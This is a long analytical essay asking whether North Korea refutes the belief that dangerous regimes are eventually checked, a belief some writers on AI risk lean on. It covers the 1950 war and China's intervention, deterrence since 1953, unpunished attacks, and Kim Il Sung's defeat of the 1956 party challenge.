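# North Korea and the claim that uncontrolled states are eventually checked

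## The claim that uncontrolled states are eventually checked

A common belief about powerful organisations is that something eventually stops the dangerous ones: their own people overthrow them, rivals defeat them, or they soften after a leader dies. North Korea does not fit this belief easily. Kim Il Sung ruled it from 1948 until 1994, his son Kim Jong Il until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong Un has ruled it since. Scholars commonly class it as totalitarian, and its government has outlasted a war, a famine, the loss of Soviet aid, the deaths of two rulers and twenty years of United Nations sanctions. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also use the belief that dangerous organisations are eventually stopped. Some of them see in the record of states and companies a reason to hope that humans can control agents far stronger than any one person.

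*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article by Stephen Clare for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, contains both the claim that uncontrolled states are eventually checked and a difficult case for it, North Korea. The article is about stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time or for ever. One passage says that the Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, the Soviets ruled Russia for 79, and the Kim dynasty has survived "76 years and counting". The next sentence begins "They have inevitably fallen", although the Kim dynasty is still in power.

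The Soviet figure of 79 years is also wrong. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 74 years later. The error matters because it makes the Kims look as if they were nearing a known limit in 2024, when they had already ruled for longer than the Soviets. By December 2026 they had ruled for 78 years.

80,000 Hours also makes the claim in weaker forms. It writes that nobody has yet entrenched an oppressive regime "in unchanging form for more than a century or so". *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), its newsletter announcing the article, says that even the most successful totalitarian regimes "rarely survive more than a few decades". Unlike "inevitably", "rarely" allows for exceptions such as North Korea. The century limit is true but has hardly been tested, since a state founded in 1917 could not have lasted a century before 2017.

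The article names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: external competition, internal resistance and the "succession problem" that follows a dictator's death. It argues that advanced AI could weaken all three, but still puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. North Korea has survived all three forces without help from AI.

### How states entered the argument about AI

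Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, expressed an early optimistic view in *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, an Axios interview from about 2017. The interviewer described a trading program told to maximise returns, which buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that there are many "checks and balances built into society to prevent evil from having infinite power". He gave the example of companies, most of which just maximise profits, while rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire. Gizmodo objected the next day that those checks were under strain, and that the United States was dismantling agencies that protect the public from profitable harms. Another difficulty is that laws restrain a company because a state enforces them through courts and police, and no comparable authority exists above the state.

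In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) turns the comparison with companies into a full argument. She first sets out the usual case for existential risk from AI. It holds that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, and that those goals will probably be terrible by human standards because nobody knows how to specify good ones or instil them. A world full of such systems will therefore probably go very badly, either because they rapidly destroy humanity or because they gradually gather power and resources until they permanently control its future.

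Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument, and most of it still sounds plausible. Corporations pursue goals, nobody can give one exactly the right goal, and corporations have more power and resources than individuals do. Yet people do not generally think that corporations will end the human race. So the argument either proves too much or omits whatever keeps corporations manageable. Grace suggests that corporations may be manageable because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or because they are not smart or coherent enough to be deadly. A defender of the AI argument may appeal to such differences, but then has to add them to the argument. Grace describes a present world in which powerful organisations cause problems that people and other organisations can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

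If the worst AI risks come from the most powerful systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. Governments also have a worse record than companies. They built nuclear arsenals and apparently came close to using them on several occasions, and some seized enormous power and brought disaster on the people they ruled. Companies might have behaved the same way if governments had let them, but no government would allow a company its own warheads, so companies have a milder record partly because states restrained them. On the other hand, no government has ever ruled everyone, and none so far looks likely to last forever. It isn't clear, then, whether the record of states is reassuring about AI, and much depends on why those two limits have held.

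In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (2025), Aleksandr Bowkis responds to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's worry that there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis argues that nation states are such an example, because they pool the skills of many people and do things no individual could, yet humanity has mostly managed to steer them. He adds that people have controlled states and large corporations only by getting a similarly powerful entity to apply penalties and rewards, as when one state sanctions another or the European Union legislates against social media companies, and that even this has sometimes failed.

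If Bowkis is right, North Korea should have been controllable, since far stronger states have fought it, bargained with it and sanctioned it. But the strong agents must also push the same way. China and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, were North Korea's patrons, meaning that their aid, trade or protection helped the regime survive. In the 80,000 Hours article, Clare made the related argument that most countries have a strong incentive to work against a rising totalitarian superpower, because it would be bad for every other country. In a short response, David Althaus singled out that step as a likely point of disagreement. He also thought it considerably more probable than Clare did that such a regime would come to control a substantial part of humanity's future.

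### What would count as a check

States and companies are both collective agents, meaning organisations that pursue goals and can do what no single person can. Saying that an organisation has goals is always a simplification, since factions inside it want different things. It is less of a simplification than usual for North Korea, where the state's identity has become almost indistinguishable from that of its leader, according to *BTI 2026 Country Report North Korea* (2026), a survey of the country's politics and economy by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung.

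A check is an event in which citizens, elites or outsiders end a regime or force it to stop its gravest abuses. It is internal if people inside the state bring it about, and external if other states or international bodies do. UN News' *DPR Korea* (2025) reports that North Korea has ratified two more human rights treaties, and that escapees told United Nations investigators of some improvements in how guards treat detainees. These changes may matter a good deal to prisoners, but they are not a check, because the executions and the punishment of dissent continue.

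Containment means limiting the harm a state does abroad without ending its regime or changing how it rules at home. Life in a contained state can therefore be terrible even if its neighbours find the state tolerable.

With these terms, the belief that uncontrolled states are eventually checked separates into three claims, which need different evidence:

- Eventual fall: every such regime falls at some time.
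- Timely fall: every such regime falls soon enough to prevent great harm.
- Limited harm: the harm such a regime does stays limited, even if it never falls.

Eventual fall is the safest of these and the least useful. No surviving regime can refute it, because a believer can always wait longer, and it would be true of a regime that lasted a thousand years. (How much one long survival should lower anyone's confidence is a statistical question, and a hard one with so few cases.)

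Most people would want this belief to promise a timely fall, but Cambodia casts doubt on that even without the example of North Korea. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years before they were defeated militarily, but 80,000 Hours notes that they murdered about a quarter of the population in that time. Their defeat came quickly by historical standards, but too late to prevent those deaths. North Koreans have lived through famine, prison camps and public executions, and the state has still not been checked.

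Whether the harm has been limited depends on whose harm counts. Korea has had no full-scale war since 1953, which gives the claim some support if one considers only other countries, though North Korea's nuclear weapons mean that war could break out abruptly. It is hard to see how the harm to North Koreans themselves has been limited, except that it stops at the border.

Writers easily shift between these claims. LeCun's remark that society keeps evil from having "infinite power" and Grace's "under control" are about limited harm, while the 80,000 Hours sentence is about eventual fall. Evidence that dictatorships eventually fall does not by itself show that they fall in time to limit the harm.

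### Whether North Korea is still totalitarian

A totalitarian state seeks to control all organised life through a single party, an official ideology, surveillance and terror. *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1965) gives the classic list of six traits: an all-embracing ideology, a single mass party typically led by one man, a system of terror, near-complete control of mass communication, near-complete control of weapons, and central direction of the economy.

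Few dispute that North Korea was totalitarian under Kim Il Sung. The disagreement is about the years after him, when the economy collapsed in the 1990s and people turned to markets to feed themselves. In *Kim Jong Il and North Korea*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Andrew Scobell (2006) found all six traits of totalitarianism present but several weakened. Bribery was rampant, fear was no longer pervasive, and at least 100,000 people had crossed into China, at least temporarily. Scobell called the country an "eroding totalitarian regime". He distinguished it from "post-totalitarian" systems such as China in the 1990s, where the dictator's power has weakened, some dissent has emerged and ideology mainly serves economic development and party rule.

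Patrick McEachern argued in *Inside the red box* (2009) that Kim Il Sung's rule had been totalitarian but that Kim Jong Il ran a post-totalitarian state, in which the military, the party and the cabinet had limited autonomy and competed over policy. Kim Jong Il and a few advisers still made the final decisions. In *State, Society and Markets in North Korea*, Andrew Yeo still calls the state totalitarian, but he considers the rise of markets perhaps the most significant change in the country in three decades. He reports that most specialists think markets remain embedded in the state and bring it revenue, while a more hopeful minority expects markets to loosen the state's hold.

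Recent evidence is also mixed. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes an absolute one-man dictatorship that leaves "no political or social space outside its reach", but the same report describes a de facto mixed economy with around 450 officially sanctioned markets and says some citizens criticise the regime in private. According to BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*, the UN human rights office's review of the years since 2014 (OHCHR, 2025) found that the state had extended its control over "all aspects of citizens' lives", with more pervasive surveillance and more frequent use of the death penalty.

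Whether North Korea is still totalitarian depends partly on the definition. A glossary at Auburn University includes centralised state planning in its definition, and by that test North Korea has become a doubtful case because buying and selling have spread. It still qualifies under a definition based on control of organised life, because independent associations remain nonexistent. The second definition seems more useful here, because a check on the ruler depends on people being able to combine against him, and market trading does not give them a way to do that.

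The label also affects whether North Korea counts against the claim. Someone who holds that North Korea stopped being totalitarian in the 1990s can say that it fits the pattern, because the totalitarian regime lasted about half a century and then decayed into something else. The 80,000 Hours phrase "in unchanging form" leaves room for this argument. But if decay of this kind counts as a fall, the claim that such regimes eventually fall is very easy to satisfy. The same family, party and security services stayed in charge, and nobody made them stop the abuses. Scobell thought totalitarianism was unlikely to survive another change of leader, but Kim Jong Il died five years later, and the tightening that the UN office describes happened under his son.

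### From 1945 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Japanese rule of Korea ends. Soviet troops occupy the north, American troops the south. |
| 1948 | Two Korean states form. Kim Il Sung heads the northern one. |
| 1950–53 | North Korea invades the South. The war ends in an armistice. |
| 1956 | Senior party members challenge Kim Il Sung and lose. |
| 1961 | North Korea and China sign a treaty of mutual assistance. |
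| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves, and North Korea loses its aid. |
| 1994 | Kim Il Sung dies and Kim Jong Il takes over. Famine follows. |
| 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device. The UN Security Council imposes sanctions. |
| 2011 | Kim Jong Il dies and Kim Jong Un takes over. |
| 2018–19 | Kim Jong Un meets US President Donald Trump three times. Disarmament talks fail. |
| 2020 | North Korea closes its borders against COVID-19. |
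| 2024 | Kim calls for the constitution to name South Korea the "principal enemy" and signs a mutual defence treaty with Russia. |
| 2026 | China's president, Xi Jinping, visits in June. Kim makes a state visit to Beijing in December. |

The regime was in a comfortable position in the last weeks of this timeline. In late November 2026, Kim inspected warhead designs and rejected seeking "recognition" from other countries, according to state media reports relayed by Zwirko (2026) in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*. Days later, he was in Beijing for what Reuters' *North Korean leader Kim makes first state visit to China* (2026) described as the first state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982. Xi promised that China's support for Kim's leadership would not change, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). O'Carroll (2026),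 in *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties without sacrificing nukes*, saw the trip as proof that Kim could keep both great-power patrons while greatly speeding up the weapons programme.

Almost everything known about North Korea comes from a few narrow sources with a stake in what they report. Two of the reports just cited rely on state media, one North Korean and the other Chinese, and both governments had reasons to stage the events described. The UN office relied on more than 300 interviews with people who had escaped, and people who risk their lives to leave are unlikely to be typical of those who stay. Many outside analysts work for governments that treat North Korea as an enemy. Bertelsmann Stiftung's table of key indicators lacks even basic figures for income per head, inequality, poverty and human development.

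Foreign observers therefore read too much into small signs. When many public portraits of Kim Jong Il came down in late 2004, they wondered whether the personality cult was shrinking or a power struggle had begun. Scobell pointed out that officials might have removed the portraits to clean or update them. Kim stayed in power until he died in 2011.

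## The war of 1950 and the deterrence that followed

Outside powers have come close to ending the North Korean state only once, in October 1950. Within about a week, Joseph Stalin told Kim Il Sung to abandon the country and United Nations forces captured Pyongyang. The regime survived because China sent troops. Since 1953, deterrence has kept each side from trying again to conquer the other.

### From invasion to near-defeat

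The war began with the North's own attempt to conquer the South. Kim needed Stalin's approval and got it in early 1950. Hwang (2010), in *The Role and Responsibilities of China and the Former Soviet Union in the Korean War*, describes the terms: the Soviet Union would supply weapons, and China would send troops if the Americans intervened. The historian Shen Zhihua, in *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War*, argues that Stalin approved the war mainly to keep using a port and a railway in north-east China. A new treaty would soon return both to China but let the Soviets use them if a war broke out in Asia.

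On 25 June 1950 about 90,000 northern soldiers crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided Korea since 1945. They took Seoul in three days, and by August they held everything except the south-eastern corner around the port of Busan. The UN Security Council could ask its members to help the South repel the attack only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and so could not use his veto.

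On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the UN forces, landed troops at Inchon, a port near Seoul and far behind the northern army's front. The landing cut that army off from its supplies. Two weeks later Terenty Shtykov, the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, reported in *Telegram from Shtykov to Gromyko and Stalin* (1950) that UN forces had cut off two army groups, one of six divisions and two brigades and the other of seven divisions. He wrote that the North Koreans had no reserves ready to resist an advance to the 38th parallel, and that some of their new units had only training weapons. He described Kim and his foreign minister, Pak Hon Yong, as nervous.

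Kim and Pak wrote to Stalin the same day, in a letter that Ambassador Shtykov forwarded in *Cable No. 600308, Shtykov to Stalin* (1950). They warned that if the enemy attacked the North before new divisions were ready, "we will not be able to stop the enemy with our own forces". They asked for Soviet troops or, failing that, for volunteers from China and other communist countries. Shtykov's own assessment was just as bleak, which suggests that they were not exaggerating their weakness to get help.

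UN policy then changed from repelling an invasion to removing the government that had launched it. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council, so the United States took the question to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 7 October the Assembly adopted *The problem of the independence of Korea* (1950) by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions. It recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea, and elections for a single government. South Korean troops had already crossed the parallel on 1 October, and American troops followed within days of the vote. Pyongyang fell on 19 October, according to CFR Education's *Korean War in 1950 (UNSC)*.

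### Why China intervened

China's leaders nearly stayed out of the war. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016), by the historian Donggil Kim, uses Russian and Chinese documents to reconstruct their decisions almost day by day. Mao Zedong was eager to send troops in July and August, while the North was winning or at least holding its ground, but Stalin discouraged it. Mao became more cautious after Inchon. In a message of 2 October, he turned down Stalin's request for troops, saying that his army was too weak, that a clash with the United States would ruin China's plans for reconstruction, and that many in his party objected. On 5 October, the Politburo agreed to intervene on condition that the Soviet Union provided weapons and air cover.

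On 11 October Stalin told Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that Soviet aircraft could not come for at least two months. They agreed that China should stay out, and Mao endorsed their decision the next day. Stalin then ordered Kim Il Sung to evacuate. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian of the war interviewed for American RadioWorks' *Saving North Korea*, concludes that Stalin would rather have lost all of North Korea than fight the Americans.

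The evacuation order stood for about a day. On 13 October the Chinese Politburo reversed itself, and Stalin, in *Ciphered Telegram from Feng Xi (Stalin) to Kim Il Sung* (1950), asked Kim to postpone the evacuation. *Ciphered Telegram, Shtykov to Feng Xi (Stalin)* (1950), a reply from Pyongyang, reports that Kim found Stalin's advice very hard to accept but would follow it. The archive's summary links this reply to the postponement. Donggil Kim reads it as the answer to the evacuation order, which is more plausible because Kim Il Sung is unlikely to have found a postponement hard to accept.

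Historians still disagree about why Mao changed his mind. For decades most Western scholars held that the American decision to cross the parallel triggered the intervention, and that China would have stayed out if UN forces had stopped there. Others stress Mao's commitment to revolution in Asia. Shen thinks Mao was determined to enter the war throughout. In Shen's account, Mao saw that he would lose Stalin's trust if he let the Kim regime collapse, and he had already made an enemy of Washington.

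Donggil Kim's explanation depends on a miscalculation, in which limits meant to keep China out of the war made entering it seem to carry little risk. The Americans had tried to reassure China by keeping all but South Korean troops well away from its border. In late September, MacArthur ordered the other UN forces to stop at a line across the narrow part of the peninsula, a little north of Pyongyang and Wonsan, and Britain passed similar assurances to Beijing through India. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, argued that if Chinese troops took up positions in the mountains north of that line, the enemy would halt. China would then have a buffer, and six months to rearm, without having to fight.

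Mao's words that evening, relayed in *Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Filippov (Stalin)* (1950), are consistent with this account. He said that American troops on the border would be a constant menace to north-east China, and that his first nine divisions, though poorly armed, could fight the South Koreans. He was asking for arms on credit in the same conversation, so he had reason to sound committed.

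UN forces kept advancing instead of halting as expected. MacArthur moved the limit of their advance farther north on 17 October and abolished it on the 24th. Chinese forces had begun crossing the border on the 19th, and they attacked on the 25th. By January 1951 they had retaken Seoul.

### What success would have required

Without China's intervention, the regime would very probably have lost all its territory. The North's leaders, the Soviet ambassador and Stalin all expected this, and Stalin was ready to accept it. The war might still have continued, because Stalin planned for part of the northern army to fight on as guerrillas while recruits formed new divisions in north-east China with Soviet weapons. Kim Il Sung might then have led an exile army, much as he had fought the Japanese from Manchuria in the 1930s. That would still have been an external check, because he would no longer have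 ruled a state.

If UN forces had stopped at the parallel, China might have stayed out, but the regime would have remained in power. If they had stopped near Pyongyang and Wonsan, the regime would have kept a strip of mountains under Chinese protection. Mao told Zhou that his troops would not attack those two cities for six months if the enemy stayed there, after which he would reconsider. To end the regime, UN forces had to take the rest of the country as well, and China had to tolerate an American ally on its border. China became less likely to tolerate this as UN forces moved further north.

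How close North Korea came to destruction depends on which historian is right about Mao. If Donggil Kim is right, the North survived because of one meeting and a mistaken forecast, and slightly different events that October would have ended it. If Shen is right, China would probably have intervened anyway, and the North was never as close to defeat as the map suggested. On either account, the North had lost to stronger states, much as the optimistic view predicts for a dangerous aggressor, and it survived only because China, another strong state, decided that a North Korean defeat would be worse than a war.

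### The dead, the bombing and the official story

The front settled near the 38th parallel in 1951, but the fighting continued for two more years while negotiators argued, largely over prisoners. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. Most estimates lie between two and three million, though some are higher, and civilians probably made up more than half. For the North alone, estimates range from about one million to two million, out of a pre-war population of nine or ten million. About 36,500 Americans died. China's official figure for its dead is about 197,000, and some Western estimates are twice that.

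Air attacks caused many of the deaths in the North. American aircraft dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs on Korea, more than the United States had used in the whole Pacific theatre of the Second World War, as well as more than 30,000 tons of napalm. The US Air Force assessed that the bombing had destroyed at least half of most main cities in the North.

The regime's official history still holds that the Americans and the South started the war and that Kim Il Sung defeated them, and it celebrates the anniversary of the armistice as Victory Day. Soviet records disprove the claim about who started the war, and the letter to Stalin is hard to reconcile with the claim of victory. Pak Hon Yong, who signed that letter with Kim, later became a scapegoat for the war's failure, and Kim had him executed as an American spy.

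Survivors of the bombing did not need propaganda to believe that the United States could destroy their towns. This made it easier for the state to present a huge army, constant vigilance and obedience to one leader as necessary for safety. The near-defeat may also have affected Kim. Weathersby suggests that Stalin's order to evacuate traumatized Kim, which helps explain why he was so obstinate and aggressive afterwards. That is plausible, though Kim had already been aggressive enough to start the war.

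### The armistice and mutual deterrence

The UN, North Korean and Chinese commanders signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to continue the war until he had unified the country, and refused to sign. The armistice stopped the fighting, set a demarcation line with a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide, and provided for the exchange of prisoners. The political conference it recommended to settle the Korean question met in Geneva in 1954 and failed, and no peace treaty has followed.

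The United States gave Rhee a defence treaty in October 1953, partly in exchange for his promise not to obstruct the armistice. American troops have stayed in the South ever since, about 28,500 of them in recent years. They make it nearly certain that a northern invasion would mean war with the United States. The alliance also restrains the South from invading the North, because the treaty commits the United States to help only if the South is attacked.

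The treaty of 1961 obliges China to give immediate military help if anyone attacks North Korea. Its wording does not cover a war that North Korea starts. China has also sometimes restrained North Korea. When Kim Il Sung visited Beijing in April 1975, with South Vietnam about to fall, he spoke publicly of being ready for war, and the Chinese leaders did not encourage him.

The North's most direct protection is Seoul's closeness to the border. The city centre is about 50 kilometres away, and roughly half of South Koreans live in and around the city. The North keeps thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the demilitarised zone, and although most cannot reach central Seoul, the long-range ones can. Estimates of the casualties in the first hours of a bombardment run from a few thousand to well over a hundred thousand, depending mainly on whether the gunners aim at soldiers or civilians. American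 planners worried about this threat in 1994, when they considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, more than a decade before the North first tested a nuclear weapon.

It is hard to prove that deterrence prevented a second invasion, since the North may not have wanted one after 1953. Deterrence has more clearly restrained the other side, because any government tempted to conquer the North, as MacArthur tried to do in 1950, has had to weigh the risk of losing much of Seoul and fighting China again. The arrangement that contains the North therefore also protects it from being checked from outside.

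### Attacks that did not lead to war

Deterrence has not stopped smaller attacks.

| Year | Attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | The North seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. One sailor died. | The United States signed an apology, which it disowned at the same moment, and got the other 82 men back after eleven months. |
| 1983 | Northern agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon, Burma. They killed 21 people, including four ministers, but missed the president, Chun Doo-hwan. | Burma broke off relations with the North. The South did not retaliate by force. |
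| 1987 | Northern agents planted a bomb on a Korean Air flight. All 115 people aboard died. | The United States listed the North as a state sponsor of terrorism. |
| 2010 | A torpedo sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed the North, which denies it. | The South cut off most trade. The Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker. |

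Each time, the victims had particular reasons for restraint. In 1968 the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam, and an attack could have led to the deaths of the captured crew. In 1983 Washington urged Chun not to retaliate, and he held back his own generals. The airliner exploded a few weeks before a presidential election in the South and less than a year before the Seoul Olympics. The *Cheonan* investigation took almost two months, and by then a strike would have looked more like starting a new fight than self-defence.

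North Korea's enemies also had the same two bad options. A small reprisal would have changed little in Pyongyang, and a large one could have brought shells down on Seoul. The North could therefore kill dozens of people at a time without risking its survival, as long as its enemies didn't consider any single attack worth a war. When it shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in November 2010 and killed four people, the South fired back, and the exchange ended there.

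### What deterrence costs now

South Korea's defence budget for 2027 is 72.6 trillion won, or about $54.7 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). That is 7.3% more than in 2026 and nearly 9% of the national budget. It is far more than North Korea's annual income, which South Korea's central bank has put at a little over 40 trillion won in recent years. Deterring the North does not account for all of this spending, since South Korea lies between China and Japan and would want an army anyway.

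The budget sets aside about 11.9 trillion won, a third more than in 2026, for self-reliant defence and for taking over wartime command of South Korean troops, which an American general would still hold if war broke out. Most young South Korean men have to serve for at least eighteen months, and the number of young men falls every year. The defence ministry plans to partly make up for the decline by increasing "full-time reserve" posts from 3,700 to 7,000.

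## The 1956 challenge inside the party

By 1953 North Korea's enemies could no longer easily invade it, but Kim Il Sung still depended on the Soviet Union and China, and some of his senior colleagues had closer ties to those allies than to him. In August 1956 several of these colleagues criticised him at a meeting of the party's Central Committee. No senior officials have challenged a North Korean ruler so openly since. Kim punished his critics, but the Soviet Union and China made him reverse the punishments. Within about a year he was purging his critics again.

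### The party after Stalin

Historians usually sort the early leaders of the Workers' Party into four factions: communists who had worked underground in Korea, veterans of the Chinese communist base at Yan'an, ethnic Koreans whom Moscow had sent from the Soviet Union, and Kim Il Sung's companions from the guerrilla war in Manchuria. According to Jung-eun Kim's 2022 Heidelberg dissertation, *Social Control System and Autocratic Regime Stability in North Korea*, Kim Il Sung's group looked the weakest in 1945. By the end of 1953, Kim Il Sung had destroyed most of the underground communists, who were led by Pak Hon Yong.

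The historian James Person thinks "faction" is the wrong word for the Soviet and Yan'an Koreans. In *We Need Help from Outside* (2006), a study based on Soviet party files, he describes them as loose social circles that Kim labelled factions in order to purge them. Later, in *Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Issue 16*, he called 1956 a contest between visions of socialist modernisation. The difference matters because a faction wants its own people in power, while critics of a policy may be satisfied if the leader changes course.

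Kim's plan for rebuilding after the war put about three-quarters of capital investment into heavy industry, and a food crisis followed. Soviet and Yan'an Koreans wanted more food and consumer goods, as Stalin's successors were promising in the Soviet Union. In November 1955 Moscow agreed that Soviet Koreans in North Korean posts must take Korean citizenship or go home, so they could count on less Soviet protection. In December Kim gave the speech that launched Juche, his doctrine of national self-reliance, and in it he accused the Soviet Koreans of copying Moscow.

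On 25 February 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and the "cult of personality" around him. Kim had his own cult, but at the Workers' Party congress in April, his government acknowledged only that Korea had suffered from the cult of Pak Hon Yong, whom Kim had already purged. The congress also chose a new Standing Committee, the party's top body. Nine of its eleven full members were Kim's old comrades or loyalists.

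### What the critics planned

The critics first tried to get foreign leaders to speak for them. Kim spent June and half of July 1956 touring communist countries in search of aid. While he was away, Yi Sang Jo, his ambassador in Moscow, told a Soviet official that the party needed "help from outside". Yi wanted Khrushchev or Mao Zedong to talk to Kim, and a wide circle of Korean officials to hear what they said. Soviet leaders did advise Kim to change his ways. He told colleagues that he would, but gradually and without involving the whole party.

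After he returned, the critics decided to speak at the next plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, scheduled for 2 August. Four of them visited the Soviet embassy separately between 20 and 24 July. One was Yi Pil Gyu, who ran the department of construction materials. He told the chargé d'affaires, A. M. Petrov, that a group wanted to replace the leadership and could do so either by criticism within the party or by "forcible upheaval". Yi doubted that criticism would work.

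Historians disagree about whether the critics meant to remove Kim. Andrei Lankov, who wrote a history of the crisis from Soviet documents, thinks they intended from the start to vote him out. James Person thinks most would have kept him if he had admitted his mistakes and dismissed his worst appointees. Yi Pil Gyu's remarks fit Lankov's view better, while Yi Sang Jo's description of Kim as a young leader with a good past who had studied too little is closer to Person's. The critics may not have agreed among themselves.

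Kim Il Sung's critics told too many people about their plan. Pak Chang Ok, a Soviet Korean deputy premier, tried to recruit the foreign minister, Nam Il, who went to the Soviet embassy for advice. Petrov suggested that Nam Il talk the Soviet Koreans out of it, because their criticism might look like a Soviet plot. Person thinks Nam Il then warned Kim Il Sung. In Jung-eun Kim's account, Choe Yong Gon, an old guerrilla comrade of Kim Il Sung, had already sent him a telegram about the plan while Kim was abroad.

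Forewarned, Kim postponed the plenum until 30 August and announced the date only the day before. He sent one critic to Moscow to study and told another, the deputy premier Pak Ui Wan, that he had files on Pak's misuse of state money and would produce them if Pak spoke against him.

### The August plenum

The official agenda was Kim's trip and the health service. Yun Kong Hum, the minister of trade, spoke for the critics. He said the party had ignored the Soviet congress and kept its personality cult. He also objected that Choe Yong Gon had become the party's vice-chairman immediately after leading a different party. Choe stood up and called him a dog. Kim's supporters shouted until Yun had to stop.

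Most of the Soviet Koreans who had promised to join the criticism kept quiet. Choe Chang Ik, a senior Yan'an veteran and one of the critics' leaders, retreated to saying that the party's policies were correct but that the cult was a sore point. Pak Chang Ok denied belonging to any group, and hecklers silenced him too. Yun and three others fled to China. The Central Committee expelled the four from the party and removed Choe Chang Ik and Pak Chang Ok from the committee.

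The critics needed a majority of the Central Committee to win, but Kim had packed it with his supporters four months earlier. Person adds that the critics could offer undecided members little that Kim couldn't. They also had no support from troops or police, and Petrov had already discouraged them.

### The Soviet and Chinese intervention

China refused to send the fugitives back. They defended themselves and asked the Chinese party for support in *Letter from Seo Hwi, Yun Gong-heum, Li Pil-gyu, and Kim Gwan* (1956), while Yi Sang Jo wrote to Khrushchev. On 18 September Anastas Mikoyan, one of the most senior Soviet leaders, met Mao in Beijing. Mao began by asking what they should do about "the Korea problem", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Chairman Mao's conversation with a Soviet Communist Party Committee Delegation* (1956). Mao had his own grievance against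 Kim. Mikoyan reported to Moscow that Kim had seemed to accept Mao's advice to spare Pak Hon Yong, but had then gone home and executed him.

The Soviets and Chinese agreed to send a joint delegation under Mikoyan and Peng Dehuai, China's wartime commander, who had often humiliated Kim. The delegation's aims were modest. In a Soviet account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Soviet side told Mao that both parties trusted Kim but could not approve of his methods. Mao admitted that the Koreans might not listen, according to the archive's summary of *Record of a Meeting between the Soviet and Chinese Delegations* (1956).

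At first Kim listened. On 22 September he asked for another talk with Mikoyan, which lasted from nine in the evening until two in the morning. Mikoyan (1956) wrote in *Telegram from A. Mikoyan to the CPSU Central Committee* that it opened with the five-year plan and a chemical works Kim wanted for fertiliser. Kim needed Soviet economic help, so he had reason to be agreeable. The next day a new plenum put Choe Chang Ik and Pak Chang Ok back on the Central Committee and restored the fugitives' party membership. Kim also promised not to purge senior officials on a large scale.

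The effects lasted into the winter. In late December the Soviet ambassador, V. I. Ivanov, sent Moscow a long assessment, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists as *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Report on the Situation* (1956). He reported that propagandists had stopped glorifying Kim, some expelled members were back in the party, and local officials were facing bolder criticism. Kim had also shelved several large factories after his summer trip, and the government raised wages by 35% in November.

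But Ivanov noticed that Kim made the political changes grudgingly. Kim had agreed to publish the full September decision in the press, but printed only a short notice without the awkward parts. He had also agreed to free Pak Il U, a Yan'an veteran whom the Chinese valued, but had not done so. Officials in Pyongyang who had sided with the critics lost their jobs after the September plenum, and several escaped to China. Most party members still heard that the critics had plotted to seize power and that a generous leadership had forgiven them.

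Ivanov was partly judging his own government's success, so he may have exaggerated the improvement. In the same document, he wrote that the working masses supported the party and that a third of townspeople lived in half-dugouts and flimsy huts.

### Why Kim could undo it

The September decisions depended on continued pressure from Moscow and Beijing, because nobody inside North Korea could enforce them. Choe and Pak had their seats back, but Kim still controlled appointments and the police.

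A month after the September plenum, Hungary revolted. Mikoyan had gone to Budapest in July to help remove Mátyás Rákosi, the Stalinist leader, and by November Soviet tanks were fighting in the city. Replacing a Stalinist leader now seemed to risk losing a communist state. North Korea seemed especially exposed because a rival Korean government was just across the border. In late November, several hundred students from Seoul came to the demarcation line and called on northerners to follow Hungary's example. Ivanov gave the tense political situation as the reason Pak Il U was still under arrest.

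On 30 October the Soviet government had also issued a declaration promising equality and non-interference among communist states. The promise had limits, since the Soviet army went back into Budapest five days later, but Kim's government welcomed the declaration and could cite it against a second visit from Mikoyan.

The growing quarrel between China and the Soviet Union helped Kim for longer. Mao disliked Khrushchev's attack on Stalin and increasingly wanted to lead the communist world. ChinaFile's *Why Won't China Help With North Korea?* explains that Kim was difficult but a useful ally for Beijing because he kept his distance from Moscow. In Moscow in November 1957, Mao apologised to Kim for the intervention he had helped to arrange.

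China then gave up its strongest means of pressure by withdrawing its remaining soldiers, about 250,000, from North Korea in three waves during 1958. Historians have never been sure why they left then, according to Sino-NK's *Reinterpreting the Withdrawal of Chinese Troops from North Korea, 1956-1958* (2016). Many have seen the withdrawal as Kim asserting his independence. It also suited Mao, who was trying to repair relations with North Korea and could send the troops back quickly if war broke out. Either way, Kim no longer had to worry about a foreign army in the country if he broke a promise.

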